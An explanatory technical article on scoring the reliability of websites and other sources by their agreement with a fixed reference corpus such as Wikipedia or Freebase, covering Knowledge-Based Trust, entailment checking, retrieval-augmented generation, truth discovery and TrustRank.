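# Judging source reliability by agreement with a fixed reference corpus

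## What does it mean to judge a source by its agreement with a reference corpus?

Judging a source by its agreement with a reference corpus is one way for a computer program to estimate how reliable a website, news outlet or author is. The program compares some of the source's claims with a body of text or data that its designers treat as correct, such as an encyclopedia, and gives the source a higher score when more of the claims match. Search engines, automatic fact-checkers and language models that use text from the web can use such a score, since they deal with far more sources than people could check by hand.

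Suppose a system finds an unfamiliar website about lighthouses and checks ten of its claims against an encyclopedia. Eight match. One conflicts, because the site gives 1871 as the year a tower was first lit and the encyclopedia gives 1817. The tenth claim names the tower's last keeper, and the encyclopedia has nothing about him or her. The site also has a report that the light went out permanently last month, and the system has to decide whether to pass it on.

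The *source* is whatever gets a single trust score. Here it is the website, but a designer could instead score one page, a whole newspaper or one author. The encyclopedia is the *reference corpus*, the text or database that the system treats as correct and does not revise based on the sources it judges. *Coverage* is the share of the source's claims that the reference contains anything about, here nine in ten. The *agreement rate* is the share of those checkable claims that match the reference, here eight of nine, or 89 percent. The trust score is meant to reflect the site's *reliability*, the share of its claims that are true, which the system can only infer.

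The inference can underrate or overrate the site. If someone swapped two digits in the encyclopedia and the tower did open in 1871, the site may have got all nine claims right. Or the site's owner may have copied the eight matching claims from the encyclopedia, in which case they are almost no evidence of the owner's care with facts the encyclopedia lacks. The lighthouse's closure is one such fact. An encyclopedia fixed before last month cannot include it, so any trust the system places in that claim comes from the site's record on older claims.

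An encyclopedia's gaps mostly reflect what its editors chose to write about, so the site should not lose points for naming a keeper the encyclopedia omits. Some gaps do matter, such as if the site reported a war that no encyclopedia lists. The program avoids penalizing the site for the keeper's name if it divides by only the claims it can check. Eight matches out of nine checkable claims give a score of 89 percent, while dividing by all ten claims, including the keeper's name, lowers it to 80 percent.

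*FActScore* (2023) measures how accurate a language model's long answers are. It breaks an answer into atomic facts, statements that each carry one piece of information, and reports the share supported by a chosen source that users consider trustworthy, which is not necessarily the share that is true. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists the assumptions behind the calculation: nobody can dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact has equal weight, and the source's entries neither conflict nor overlap. *It's All Training* (2026) applied the measure to answers about 500 subjects from Wikipedia. A second language model labelled each fact supported, contradicted or inconclusive, but the final score was the number of supported facts divided by the number of all facts, so an inconclusive fact lowered the score as much as a contradicted one. That is defensible when the aim is to test what a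 model can recite from Wikipedia. Applied to websites, it would penalize specialist sites most. A lighthouse site with eight claims that match the encyclopedia and twelve that go beyond it would score 40 percent, even if none of its claims were known to be wrong.

### Where a trust judgment enters a search system

A language model can answer from its *parametric knowledge*, which is what it absorbed from its training text and can state without looking anything up. It can also answer from documents that a search step puts in front of it, an arrangement that goes by the name of *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. Sunil, V and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation*, set out the steps. Ahead of time, a program turns every document in a collection into a vector, a list of numbers that captures roughly what the document is about, and stores the vectors in an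 index. When a question arrives, the program turns it into a vector as well, fetches the documents whose vectors lie closest, and places them beside the question in the model's input. The model then writes its answer. In symbols, with x for the question, y for the answer and d for a fetched document:

P(y | x) = Σ P(d | x) · P(y | x, d)

The sum runs over the fetched documents. P(d | x) is the chance that the search returns document d for question x, and P(y | x, d) is the chance that the model gives answer y when given d. Nothing in the formula depends on whether d is true. In *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, Schlichtkrull (2024) notes that designers do not usually expect such models to treat what they retrieve as untrustworthy, and describes a popular chatbot that denied war crimes after drawing on Syrian state news.

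A designer can make a system distrust some documents at several stages. The crudest method is to leave a site out of the index, so that the system never retrieves it. An *allowlist* does this by fixing in advance the only sites from which the system accepts evidence. A designer can also build trust into the ranking. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplies each document's similarity to the question by a number λ that depends on the type of source. In an invented example, a forum post with similarity 0.8 and a λ of 0.5 scores 0.40, so it ranks below a health agency's page with similarity 0.6 and a λ of 0.9, which scores 0.54.

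Trust can also shape how the model uses documents after retrieval. *ReliableRAG* (2026) gives each document a credibility score from 0 to 10 and uses reliability to guide the model's chains of reasoning. One of its test settings gives every Wikipedia text a 10 and every planted falsehood a 1. This provides an upper bound on what the method could achieve with perfect scores, but it assumes that every Wikipedia text deserves a 10.

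The last opportunity to check a source comes after the model has written its answer. In the 2025 round of TREC, a search research evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, assessors graded documents from 0 to 4 by how many parts of a question they covered. A further step checked each sentence of an answer against the document it cited (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*). A sentence that faithfully repeats a false document passes this check, so a system can catch the falsehood only by comparing the document with something outside it.

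### How a program decides that two texts agree

The comparison is simplest when the reference is a database of facts. A program extracts statements from the source as triples of subject, predicate and object, then looks for the same triples in the database. In an example from *Information Credibility in the Social Web* (Pasi and Viviani, 2020), "Giacomo Puccini is a composer" becomes (GiacomoPuccini, Profession, Composer). Pasi and Viviani list the handling of missing facts as an open problem. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015), a Google project that scored websites, compared triples with the database Freebase. A triple counted as true if Freebase contained it, false if Freebase had only a different value for the same subject and predicate, and unknown if Freebase had no value for them. This rule labeled only 26 percent of 2.8 billion triples from the web true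 or false. A separate check marked impossible triples as false, such as one giving an athlete's weight as over 1,000 pounds. The Freebase rule can also mark a correct triple as false. If a person has two professions and the database lists only one, a site that gives the other is marked wrong.

Ordinary prose isn't written as triples, so programs that compare sentences rely on entailment. A classifier takes a premise (here a passage from the reference) and a hypothesis (the source's claim) and labels the pair as entailment, neutral or contradiction. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected 570,152 such pairs for training and testing classifiers. They used photo captions to explain the classes to the paid online workers who helped write the pairs. If a photo's caption is "Two dogs are running through a field", it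 must be true that there are animals outdoors, so that pair is entailment. It might be true that some puppies are running to catch a stick, so that pair is neutral. It cannot be true of the same photo that the pets are sitting on a couch, so that pair is a contradiction.

Telling neutral from contradiction is harder than it looks from the captions. "A boat sank in the Pacific" and "a boat sank in the Atlantic" contradict each other if they describe the same boat and are neutral if they don't, and the wording doesn't show which is the case. Using captions of a single photo mostly removes this doubt, but Bowman and colleagues still found that human labellers agreed least about neutral pairs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the labellers scored 0.60 for neutral, 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction. On the open web, a program often has to guess whether two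 pages are about the same tower.

Classifiers can make it much harder to tell whether a corpus contradicts a claim or just doesn't cover it. Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026) report in *Trustworthy RAG* that a common entailment classifier, bart-large-mnli, gave a contradiction probability of about 0.99 to both contradictions and unrelated text. A system that relied on this score would treat claims about any topic missing from the corpus as contradictions. Giri and colleagues therefore count only entailment and assign a neutral score of 0.5 when there is none.

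Many newer systems prompt a language model to make the comparison. The prompt in *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) tells the model to use only the given document and to label a statement attributable, not attributable or contradictory. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) sorted the errors of a small, one-billion-parameter verifier and found that it accepted claims because they shared words with the document, misread negations and the order of events, and rejected claims when the document supported most but not all of their parts.

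An apparent gap in the reference may thus be an error in the program that checks claims against it. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, followed 293 claims through a fact-checker that searches for evidence, selects passages, has a model judge them and then applies validation rules to the verdict. With small evidence stores that made searching easy, the basic version of the system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence in fact decided. The model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. It abstained on 15, and the validation rules overturned a definite verdict on the other 18. For the claim that Labor Day cannot honour what workers have contributed, the model's reasoning correctly concluded that the evidence refuted the claim, but the model entered "supported" as its verdict. A rule then changed the verdict to "not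 enough information" because no passage backed it. A trust score built on such output would treat these claims as missing from the reference even though the reference covered them.

### Four tests that are easy to confuse

The lighthouse site agreed with the reference in content on eight claims out of nine. People often confuse this test with three others, which check whether a source resembles the reference in style, is on an approved list, or agrees with other sources. The same site could do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

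Resemblance in style is what many text-quality filters measure. Builders of language models use these filters to choose training text from the web. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the usual recipe: train a classifier to tell a small collection of good text from ordinary web pages, score every page, and keep the top fraction. For an ideal classifier the score of a page x is

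s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

where p_good(x) and p_web(x) are the probabilities of meeting such a page in the good collection and on the ordinary web. Encyclopedia prose has often set the standard. *AboutMe* (2024) lists a filter for GPT-3 that learned from Wikipedia, books and popular web text, and one for LLaMA that learned from pages Wikipedia cites; *DataComp-LM* (2024) also tried Wikipedia as its model of good text. None of these filters looks up a claim.

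Changing a page's style can raise its score without changing its facts. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in Wikipedia's style, with instructions to preserve the information. Average scores rose on all three filters, from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6 on a scale up to 5. Depending on the filter, between 5 and just over 7 percent of pages newly cleared the usual threshold of 3. The automatic rewriting will have changed some facts, so these figures are rough.

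In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the GPT-3 filter and ran it on about 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual accuracy and 7,700 from outlets rated low. They found no significant difference between the two sets of scores, though the sample was large enough to reveal quite a small one. Subject matter did affect the score. Among opinion pieces in school newspapers, those wholly about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food. The filters are still useful for selecting training text, since Nait Saada and colleagues confirm that models trained on the filtered text generally do better on benchmark questions. But it would be a mistake to treat the score as a measure of reliability.

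Under an approved list, a source passes or fails based only on its address, regardless of how it is written or what it claims. The lighthouse site fails because nobody has added it to the list. If somebody did, it would pass even though it gives the wrong date.

*Mutual cross-checking* scores sources by how well they agree with one another, without a fixed reference. Five more lighthouse sites with the date 1871 would therefore raise the first one's score, even if all five had copied it. *DataRecycle* (2026), which assembles structured data from scattered web pages, distinguishes this comparison across sources from checking extracted facts against a knowledge base. Other systems combine several signals into one score. Giri and colleagues compute a Trust Index of 0.4F + 0.35C + 0.25(1 − P), where F is how strongly the retrieved documents entail the answer, C is how well the documents agree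 with each other, and P is the estimated probability that someone has planted false text among them. Documents that share an error can score high on both F and C.

Blending can also make it unclear what a score means. *TRACE* (Chandra, El Filali and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict reliability from text alone. The training scores started as ratings of outlets, and to get more examples in the middle of the scale, the team damaged articles and lowered their scores to match. Swapping words for their opposites left an article with 40 percent of its score, which is reasonable because it reverses what the article asserts. But reducing words to their stems left 62 percent, and adding stray punctuation left 92 percent, although neither changes a fact. The resulting score mixes an outlet's reputation, the truth of its claims and the tidiness of its prose, so a user who sees 0.6 cannot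 tell which of them lowered it.

### What serves as the reference

Schlichtkrull observes that research on fact-checking typically assumes a single trustworthy source. This is usually a copy of Wikipedia from a fixed date. FEVER, one of the collections of claims that Pavlíček and colleagues used, takes Wikipedia as its standard, and their full Wikipedia stores held about twenty million passages. Fact databases such as Freebase are easier to search but hold only what fits into a triple, so they could contain the year a lighthouse opened but probably not why its keepers went on strike. For scientific claims, the reference can be a collection of research abstracts, as in the SciFact test set. An allowlist can also serve as a reference, but it has no agreement rate because it contains only names, not claims.

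The remaining candidate is the model's own training data. A model that treats a page as unreliable because it conflicts with the model's parametric knowledge is using that knowledge as a reference corpus, whether or not anyone designed it to. Nobody can look up an entry in this corpus, and it is hard to establish what it covers except by questioning the model. Schlichtkrull had GPT-3.5 write profiles of news outlets from its parametric knowledge and compared them with profiles by human volunteers. The model's profiles recovered 22.7 percent of the facts and contradicted 6.2 percent. The recovery measure was noisy, and the human profiles scored only 84.1 percent when compared with themselves. GPT-3.5 is an old model and newer ones retain more, but what they retain is still difficult to inspect.

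## How does a system turn agreement into a score for a source?

The simplest trust score for a website is its agreement rate, such as the lighthouse site's eight matches out of nine checkable claims. This rate is unreliable on the open web because most sites contain few claims that a fact database covers, and because the programs that extract claims from web pages make many mistakes, which would count against the site. Knowledge-Based Trust, which Dong and colleagues built at Google to rate websites, addresses both problems and is the fullest published design of this kind. It can use a site's agreement with Freebase, a fixed reference corpus, as a starting score, and it then adjusts the scores by comparing sites with one another.

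### Estimating facts and sources together

The method treats the subject and predicate of a triple as a question, such as what Barack Obama's nationality is, and the object as an answer. It assumes that each question has one true answer and n possible false ones. A source's accuracy A, the paper's term for reliability, is the probability that an answer it gives is true. The model of how a source answers is

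P(source gives answer v) = A if v is true, and (1 − A)/n if v is false

With A = 0.6 and n = 10, a source gives the true answer 60 percent of the time and each particular false answer 4 percent of the time. Two careless sources therefore rarely give the same wrong answer by chance, so the method treats their agreement as evidence. This reasoning fails if one source copied the other, and the method does not check for copying.

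Bayes' rule gives the probability that each answer is true. If a question has one true answer and n = 10 false ones, a source with accuracy A = 0.6 gives the true answer with probability 0.6 and any particular false answer with probability 0.04. Its support therefore multiplies an answer's weight by 0.6/0.04 = 15. In general, the multiplier is nA/(1 − A). An answer with no support keeps a weight of 1, and each answer's probability is its weight divided by the total weight of all n + 1 possible answers. A source that is only as accurate as random guessing, with A = 1/(n + 1), has a multiplier of 1 and no influence.

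Nobody knows the accuracies beforehand, so the program estimates facts and sources in turn:

1. Give every source a starting accuracy, by default 0.8.
2. Use the accuracies to compute the probability of every answer to every question.
3. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability of the answers it gives.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose a source with an accuracy of 0.6 gives three answers, and step 2 assigns them probabilities of 0.995, 0.9 and 0.4. The source's new accuracy is the average of these, 0.765, and its multiplier for the next round rises from 15 to about 33.

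This loop is older than Knowledge-Based Trust. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion*, ran it on an earlier collection of 1.6 billion triples and found that the probabilities changed a lot between the first and second rounds but little after that. They also found that the loop can get stuck. A source keeps its starting score, however many rounds are run, if it answers only one question and no other source answers that question. With an accuracy of 0.8 and n = 10, its multiplier is 40, while the ten other possible answers have a weight of 1 each. The answer's probability is therefore 40/50, or 0.8, and the source's new score, the average of that one probability, is also 0.8.

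Google's programs could extract only one triple from each of more than a billion pages. Dong and colleagues therefore let their program merge a page that has fewer than five triples with other pages from the same site. The program also randomly splits sources with more than 10,000 triples, which saves computing time and barely changes the estimates.

### Separating a site's errors from the program's errors

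An extractor is a program that pulls triples out of pages. One extractor might look for the pattern "A, the president of B" and record B as A's nationality, which is wrong if B is a company. Such mistakes far outnumber errors on the pages themselves. In the earlier paper, Dong and colleagues estimated that only about 30 percent of the extracted triples were correct. They examined 25 of the false ones and found that just one came from a false statement on a web page. In another case, an extractor had confused the Broadway show *Les Misérables* with the novel. The earlier system treated each pairing of a page with an extractor as a separate source, so it couldn't separate the page's errors from the extractor's. On average, a page's accuracy differed by 0.32 between its best and worst extractors.

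Knowledge-Based Trust adds a second layer of unknowns to the model. For each page and each triple, the program estimates whether the page really states the triple, as well as whether the triple is true. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with eight pages and five extractors, labelled E1 to E5 here, and the question of Obama's nationality:

| Page | What the page states | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 | E5 |
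|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | USA | USA | USA | USA | USA | Kenya |
| 2 | USA | USA | USA | USA | N. America | – |
| 3 | USA | USA | – | USA | N. America | – |
| 4 | USA | USA | – | USA | Kenya | – |
| 5 | Kenya | Kenya | Kenya | Kenya | Kenya | Kenya |
| 6 | Kenya | Kenya | – | Kenya | USA | – |
| 7 | nothing | – | – | Kenya | – | Kenya |
| 8 | nothing | – | – | – | – | Kenya |

Counting every extraction as a vote would give a tie, with 12 for the USA and 12 for Kenya. But most of the mistaken extractions of Kenya come from E4 and E5, which are poor extractors.

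An extractor's R is the probability that it extracts a triple the page states, and its Q is the probability that it extracts a triple the page doesn't state. If the extractor extracts a triple, the program adds log(R/Q) to the evidence that the page states it. If not, the program adds log((1 − R)/(1 − Q)), which is negative for any useful extractor. If the odds were even initially, a total of x means the probability that the page states the triple is 1/(1 + e^−x).

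E1 has R = 0.99 and Q = 0.01, so a report from it adds 4.6 and a missing report subtracts 4.6. E5 has R = Q = 0.17, so its reports add nothing. Four extractors report that page 1 gives the USA. The total is 4.6 + 3.9 + 2.8 + 0.4 = 11.7, so the probability that the page gives the USA is practically 1. Only E4 reports that page 6 gives the USA. E4 adds 0.4, but the missing reports from the better extractors subtract much more, so the total is −9.4 and the probability is practically 0. For Kenya on page 7, the total is −2.65 and the probability is about 0.07.

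Once the program has discounted the bad extractions, four pages state USA and two state Kenya. If every page has an accuracy of 0.6 and n is 10, USA has a weight of 15 × 15 × 15 × 15 = 50,625 and Kenya has a weight of 15 × 15 = 225. The nine answers that no page gives have a weight of 1 each. The probability is 0.995 for USA and 0.004 for Kenya.

The example takes each extractor's R and Q as given, but the full method estimates them in the same loop as everything else. A source's accuracy becomes a weighted average over the triples that extractors report from it:

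A = Σ P(page states triple) · P(triple is true) / Σ P(page states triple)

Extractor E5's false report of "Kenya" no longer lowers page 1's score, because the page almost certainly doesn't say that. Dong and colleagues compared the one-layer and two-layer models on simulated data, the only case in which they knew how reliable each source was. With ten simulated sources, adding extractors made the one-layer model's estimates of source accuracy considerably worse, while the two-layer model's errors stayed steady.

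### Where Freebase comes in

If every source starts at 0.8, the loop can only compare sources with one another, and the more popular answer usually wins. With Freebase as the reference corpus, each source can instead start at its agreement rate, the share of its labelled triples that match Freebase. The loop can later move a source's score away from this value, but it never revises Freebase.

The starting accuracies can decide questions that the reference doesn't cover. Suppose two lighthouse sites name one person as the tower's last keeper and a third site names someone else. With n = 10 and a starting accuracy of 0.8 for all three, each site has a multiplier of 40. The pair's answer gets a weight of 1,600 against 40 for the other, and a probability of 0.97. Now suppose the starting accuracies come from agreement with the reference, which doesn't cover keepers. If each site in the pair agrees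 with it on 40 percent of other facts and the third site agrees on 95 percent, the pair's answer has a weight of about 44 and the third site's answer has a weight of 190 and a probability of 0.78. The method's main attraction is that it uses a site's record on facts the program can check to weigh its claims about facts the program can't check.

That record is only as reliable as the labels. Dong and colleagues call their labelling rule the *local closed-world assumption*. If Freebase has at least one answer to a question, the rule assumes it has all of them and treats any other answer as false. A fully closed-world rule would also treat answers as false when Freebase has none for the question.

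Marking a triple wrong when Freebase lists only other values is safe for dates of birth, but it fails for film casts, which were often incomplete in Freebase. If Freebase lists three of a film's twelve actors, a site with the complete, correct cast would be marked right on three triples and wrong on nine, an agreement rate of 25 percent for that film. The rule also fails when two true answers differ in detail. A site that gives a person's birthplace as New York City is marked wrong if Freebase has only "USA".

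In the earlier paper, Dong and colleagues checked 20 triples to which their model had given a probability of 1.0 but which the Freebase rule labelled false. Ten were correct: five were true answers that Freebase lacked, three were more specific than Freebase's answer, and two were more general. In another case Freebase was clearly wrong, and one case was too hard to judge. The other eight were the system's mistakes. The sample is small, and triples with such strong support are more likely than most to be true, so the rule's error rate over all triples labelled false must be far lower than half. Dong and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that most questions have only one or two true answers in practice. Still, the rule's errors mainly affect sites that are more complete or more precise than the reference.

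The model also assumes, sometimes wrongly, that each question has only one true answer. The team checked 20 triples that were in Freebase but had received a probability of 0.0 from the model. In 13 cases the question had several true answers, and in the other seven the model had chosen a more general or more specific answer than the one in Freebase.

### How well the scores worked

Dong and colleagues applied Knowledge-Based Trust to 2.8 billion triples that 16 extractors had pulled from more than two billion pages. They could score a page or site only if at least five of its triples seemed to be correctly extracted. That left 119 million pages, under 6 percent of the total, and 5.6 million of 26 million websites.

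The Freebase labels and the check for impossible triples together gave 1.3 billion labelled triples for measuring the results, of which 11.5 percent were true. Square loss is the average squared gap between a triple's estimated probability and its label (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. The area under the precision-recall curve measures how well the program ranks true triples above false ones, and 1 is perfect.

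| Model | Starting scores | Square loss | Area under curve | Share of triples scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | Default | 0.131 | 0.454 | 95% |
| Two layers | Default | 0.105 | 0.439 | 85% |
| Two layers, small sources merged | Default | 0.090 | 0.449 | 94% |
| One layer | Freebase | 0.063 | 0.630 | 95% |
| Two layers | Freebase | 0.054 | 0.693 | 86% |
| Two layers, small sources merged | Freebase | 0.059 | 0.631 | 96% |

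Starting the two-layer model from Freebase cut its square loss from 0.105 to 0.054 and raised the area under the curve from 0.439 to 0.693. Using Freebase made a bigger difference than adding the second layer. The runs without Freebase gave poor probabilities, since assigning every triple the same probability, 0.115, would give a square loss of about 0.10. But they still ranked triples much better than a random order, which would give an area of only about 0.115.

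The gain from Freebase is hard to interpret because Dong and colleagues used the same labels to set the starting scores and to measure the results. They don't describe keeping any labels back for testing. In the earlier paper, they state that the labels serve both purposes and that this leads to overfitting when the sources are very small. Suppose a source consists of one page's answers about birthplaces and has one labelled triple. If the label is "true", the source starts with an accuracy of 1. The triple then tends to get a high probability, which counts as a success when checked against the same label.

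The table shows the pattern such a leak would produce. Starting from Freebase added 0.254 to the area under the curve when sources were small, but only 0.182 when the program merged them. Dong and colleagues instead explain the pattern by saying that good starting scores help most where a source has little data. Both explanations could be true.

Two results in the earlier paper also suggest caution. Setting the starting scores with only a tenth of the labels raised the area from 0.499 to 0.511, while using all of them raised it to 0.589. This doesn't prove a leak, because a tenth of the labels would also leave many small sources with none. After the team had improved the method in other ways, such as ignoring the least accurate sources, adding Freebase raised the area only from 0.552 to 0.557. The figures in the table therefore probably overstate how much a reference helps with claims it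 doesn't cover. A fairer test would set the starting scores with facts about some people and places and measure the results on others.

Dong and colleagues checked high-scoring sites by hand, without relying on Freebase's labels. They picked 100 sites at random from those with scores above 0.9 and examined ten triples from each. A site passed if at least nine triples were true, at least nine were correctly extracted, at least nine fitted the site's topic, and the facts were not mostly trivial. Eighty-five sites passed. Of the 15 that failed, 12 had too many trivial facts, two had off-topic triples and two had extraction errors, with one site failing on two counts. None failed because its facts were false. This is good evidence that high scores usually go to accurate sites, but the team didn't examine low-scoring sites in the same way, so the check doesn't show how much worse those sites are.

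The trust scores also differ from measures of popularity. PageRank, the link-based measure associated with Google's search engine, ranks a page highly if other highly ranked pages link to it. Across 2,000 random sites, PageRank was almost unrelated to the trust scores, and only 20 of the 85 sites that passed the hand check had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. So Knowledge-Based Trust can find accurate sites that few others link to.

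A list of 15 gossip sites showed the reverse. Fourteen of them were in the top 15 percent by PageRank, and all 15 were in the bottom half by trust score. The trust result is weaker than it sounds, because 52 percent of all scored sites had a trust score above 0.8, so a site in the bottom half could still have a score close to 0.8. Forums often scored low too. On Yahoo's question-and-answer site, for example, the team found a claim that the actress Catherine Zeta-Jones, who is Welsh, comes from New Zealand.

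The score can mislead even when every label is correct, as with the 12 sites that had trivial facts. Dong and colleagues describe a website about Hindi films where most of the extracted triples were statements that a film's language was Hindi. Such facts are almost impossible to get wrong. If a site has 90 of them and also names ten directors, only four correctly, it scores 94 percent, although it is only 40 percent accurate on directors. A site's owner could also raise the score on purpose by adding obvious facts. Dong and colleagues suggest giving less weight to predicates whose answers hardly vary, or to triples that appear on very many pages. They left both ideas, along with the detection of copied content, to future work.

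### Truth discovery with and without labelled facts

When sources give conflicting answers, a program has to find the true ones, usually while estimating how reliable each source is. Computer scientists call this general problem *truth discovery* or *data fusion*. Most methods use no labelled facts. The simplest is a vote, which scores each answer by the share of sources that give it. These scores are poor probabilities. If seven sources give one answer and three others each give a different one, the leading answer gets 0.7, which is probably too low. If only one source answers, its answer gets 1.0. Dong and colleagues found that in the earlier Google data, answers with a voting score of 1.0 were right only 56 percent of the time.

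Methods that estimate source reliability improve on this. *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* (Kucuk, Paton and colleagues, 2026) describes two that relax assumptions in Google's model. The Latent Truth Model allows a question to have several true answers. DART gives each source a separate reliability for each subject area, so a bookseller's site can be reliable for novels but unreliable for textbooks.

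Kucuk and colleagues also tried handing the whole problem to a language model. They put the conflicting answers into a prompt and asked GPT-4o-mini for the true ones. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a method's answers that are right with the share of right answers that it finds:

| Data | Majority vote | Best older method | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of books, from 894 sources | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
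| Directors of films, from 15 sources | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Flight times and gates, from 38 sources | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

The language model might have remembered some of the answers from its training text, and its parametric knowledge would then have acted as a hidden reference corpus. To test this, Kucuk and colleagues replaced the flight numbers with meaningless codes. The best F1 score fell only from 0.912 to 0.905, so memory seems to have contributed little there. They did not repeat the test for books and films, which are easier to memorize. The choice of model mattered far more. A Claude Sonnet model scored 0.34 with the flight prompt that worked best for GPT-4o-mini. The method outputs only answers, so a user who wanted a trust score for each source would still have to calculate one.

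Fewer methods use labelled facts. With enough labels, a program can compute each source's accuracy directly, without the loop. Otherwise, it can use the labels to guide the loop, as Knowledge-Based Trust does.

Search engines had an earlier way to spread a small amount of human judgment over the web. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, started from the observation that good sites seldom link to spam. Gyöngyi examined 1,250 candidate sites and kept 178 as trusted seeds. Each had to be free of spam and have an identifiable body behind it, such as a university, a government office or a company. Trust then flowed from the seeds along links:

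trust of a site = 0.85 × (sum of the shares it receives through links) + 0.15 × (its seed value)

In TrustRank, seed sites start with trust values that add up to 1, and all other sites start at 0. Each site divides its trust equally among the sites it links to. Gyöngyi and his colleagues ran the calculation on 31 million sites and judged the results with a sample of 748 sites that Gyöngyi had classified by hand. They sorted the sites into 20 bands by TrustRank score and, separately, by PageRank score. The top five TrustRank bands contained virtually no spam, while almost 20 percent of the sample in the second-highest PageRank band was spam.

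The seeds are a fixed reference made up of sites rather than claims. TrustRank therefore estimates whether a site is spam, and an honest site full of mistakes can score well. It also gives a score of zero to any site outside the seed set that has no incoming links, even if the site is good. More than 13 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links. Knowledge-Based Trust can rate such a site if extractors find enough triples on it.

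### Descendants in 2025 and 2026

A recent method for retrieval-augmented generation spreads human judgments as TrustRank does, but mainly along agreements and contradictions between documents. Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give each document a trust score τ between 0 and 1. Their program chooses the scores that make the following total as small as possible, where w is the program's confidence in a link between two documents, y is a user's rating (close to 1 for reliable and close to 0 for unreliable) and λ sets how much the ratings count:

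Σ w(τᵢ − τⱼ)² over supporting pairs + Σ w(τᵢ + τⱼ − 1)² over contradicting pairs + λ Σ (τᵢ − yᵢ)² over rated documents

The formula pulls supporting documents towards equal scores and contradicting documents towards scores that add up to 1. Suppose document A supports B, and B contradicts C. Without any ratings, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 make the total zero, but so do 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, so agreement alone doesn't show which side is right. If a user rates A at 0.95, the only solution gives B 0.95 and C 0.05. Freebase has a similar role in Knowledge-Based Trust, but it sets only the starting scores, while the ratings in Li and Chen's method stay in the calculation throughout.

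Li and Chen also link documents from the same source as if they supported each other. They had to invent the sources for two of their three sets of test questions, and they put true documents and planted false ones into separate groups. A single rating is therefore more informative about a whole group than it would be on the web, where most sites mix true and false claims.

Other systems don't treat every different answer as wrong. In *From Extraction to Governed Memory* (2026), a language model compares new triples with up to 30 stored ones and sorts them into four classes. A new triple's confidence rises by 0.15 if the store supports it, rises by 0.1 if it refines a stored triple, stays the same if it is novel, and falls by 0.3 if the store contradicts it. "New York City" could count as a refinement of "USA" in this system, but it would be false under Freebase's rule. The system scores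 each triple separately, so a designer would have to average over many triples to rate a source.

Newer projects also cite the older work. *MultiRAG* (2025), a framework for answering questions from several sources, cites papers on truth discovery. *Grading the Narrators* (2026), which is about tracing claims through systems of several AI agents, cites Knowledge-Based Trust.

*DataRecycle* names Knowledge-Based Trust as a motivation for its trust score but does not check facts in the same way. It calculates the score from a page's citations, its density of names and numbers, and the neutrality of its tone. Under the default settings, a page with five outside links, a wholly neutral tone and names or numbers for half of its words (excluding common ones such as "the") would score about 0.86, even if every number on it were invented. *DataRecycle* presents the score as a rough guide to which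 sources to inspect first, not as the probability that a claim is correct.

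## When does agreement with a reference show that a source is accurate?

A system can work out a source's reliability from its agreement rate if it knows how often the reference corpus is right, and if the source and the reference make *independent errors*, meaning that they are wrong about the same claims no more often than chance would produce. The simplest case is a set of yes-or-no claims, such as whether a lighthouse still has a keeper. Let s be the source's reliability and r the share of the reference's claims that are true. The two agree when both are right and also when both are wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. The agreement rate is therefore

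a = sr + (1 − s)(1 − r)

and solving for s gives

s = (a − (1 − r)) / (2r − 1)

Suppose the reference is right 90 percent of the time. A source that is right 80 percent of the time agrees with it on 74 percent of claims: 72 percent where both are right and 2 percent where both are wrong. A source that is right 95 percent of the time agrees on 86 percent. A source that is always right agrees on only 90 percent, since it contradicts the reference wherever the reference is wrong. Raw agreement understates the accuracy of all three sources but ranks them correctly, and a designer can use that ranking without knowing how accurate the reference is.

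A copy of the reference agrees with it on 100 percent of claims, so it ranks above the source that never errs, even though the copy is right on only 90 percent. With a = 1, the second formula gives a reliability of 112.5 percent, which is impossible and shows that the errors weren't independent. On average, an independent source agrees with a mostly correct reference no more often than the reference is right, so a system given r can treat a much higher rate as a sign of copying. Partial copies are harder to detect. If a site copies half of its claims from the reference and gets 60 percent of the rest right on its own, it agrees on 79 percent of claims. The formula then gives a plausible reliability of 86 percent, but the true figure is 75 percent.

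### Many wrong answers, bad references and small samples

Most claims on websites answer open questions, such as when a tower opened. If each question has n equally likely wrong answers, as Knowledge-Based Trust assumes, two sources that are both wrong agree only one time in n, and the formula becomes

a = sr + (1 − s)(1 − r)/n

The table shows the agreement rates for yes-or-no questions and for questions with ten wrong answers, with a good reference and a bad one:

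| Source | Yes-or-no, r = 0.9 | Ten wrong answers, r = 0.9 | Yes-or-no, r = 0.4 | Ten wrong answers, r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time | 74% | 72% | 44% | 33% |
| Right 95% of the time | 86% | 86% | 41% | 38% |
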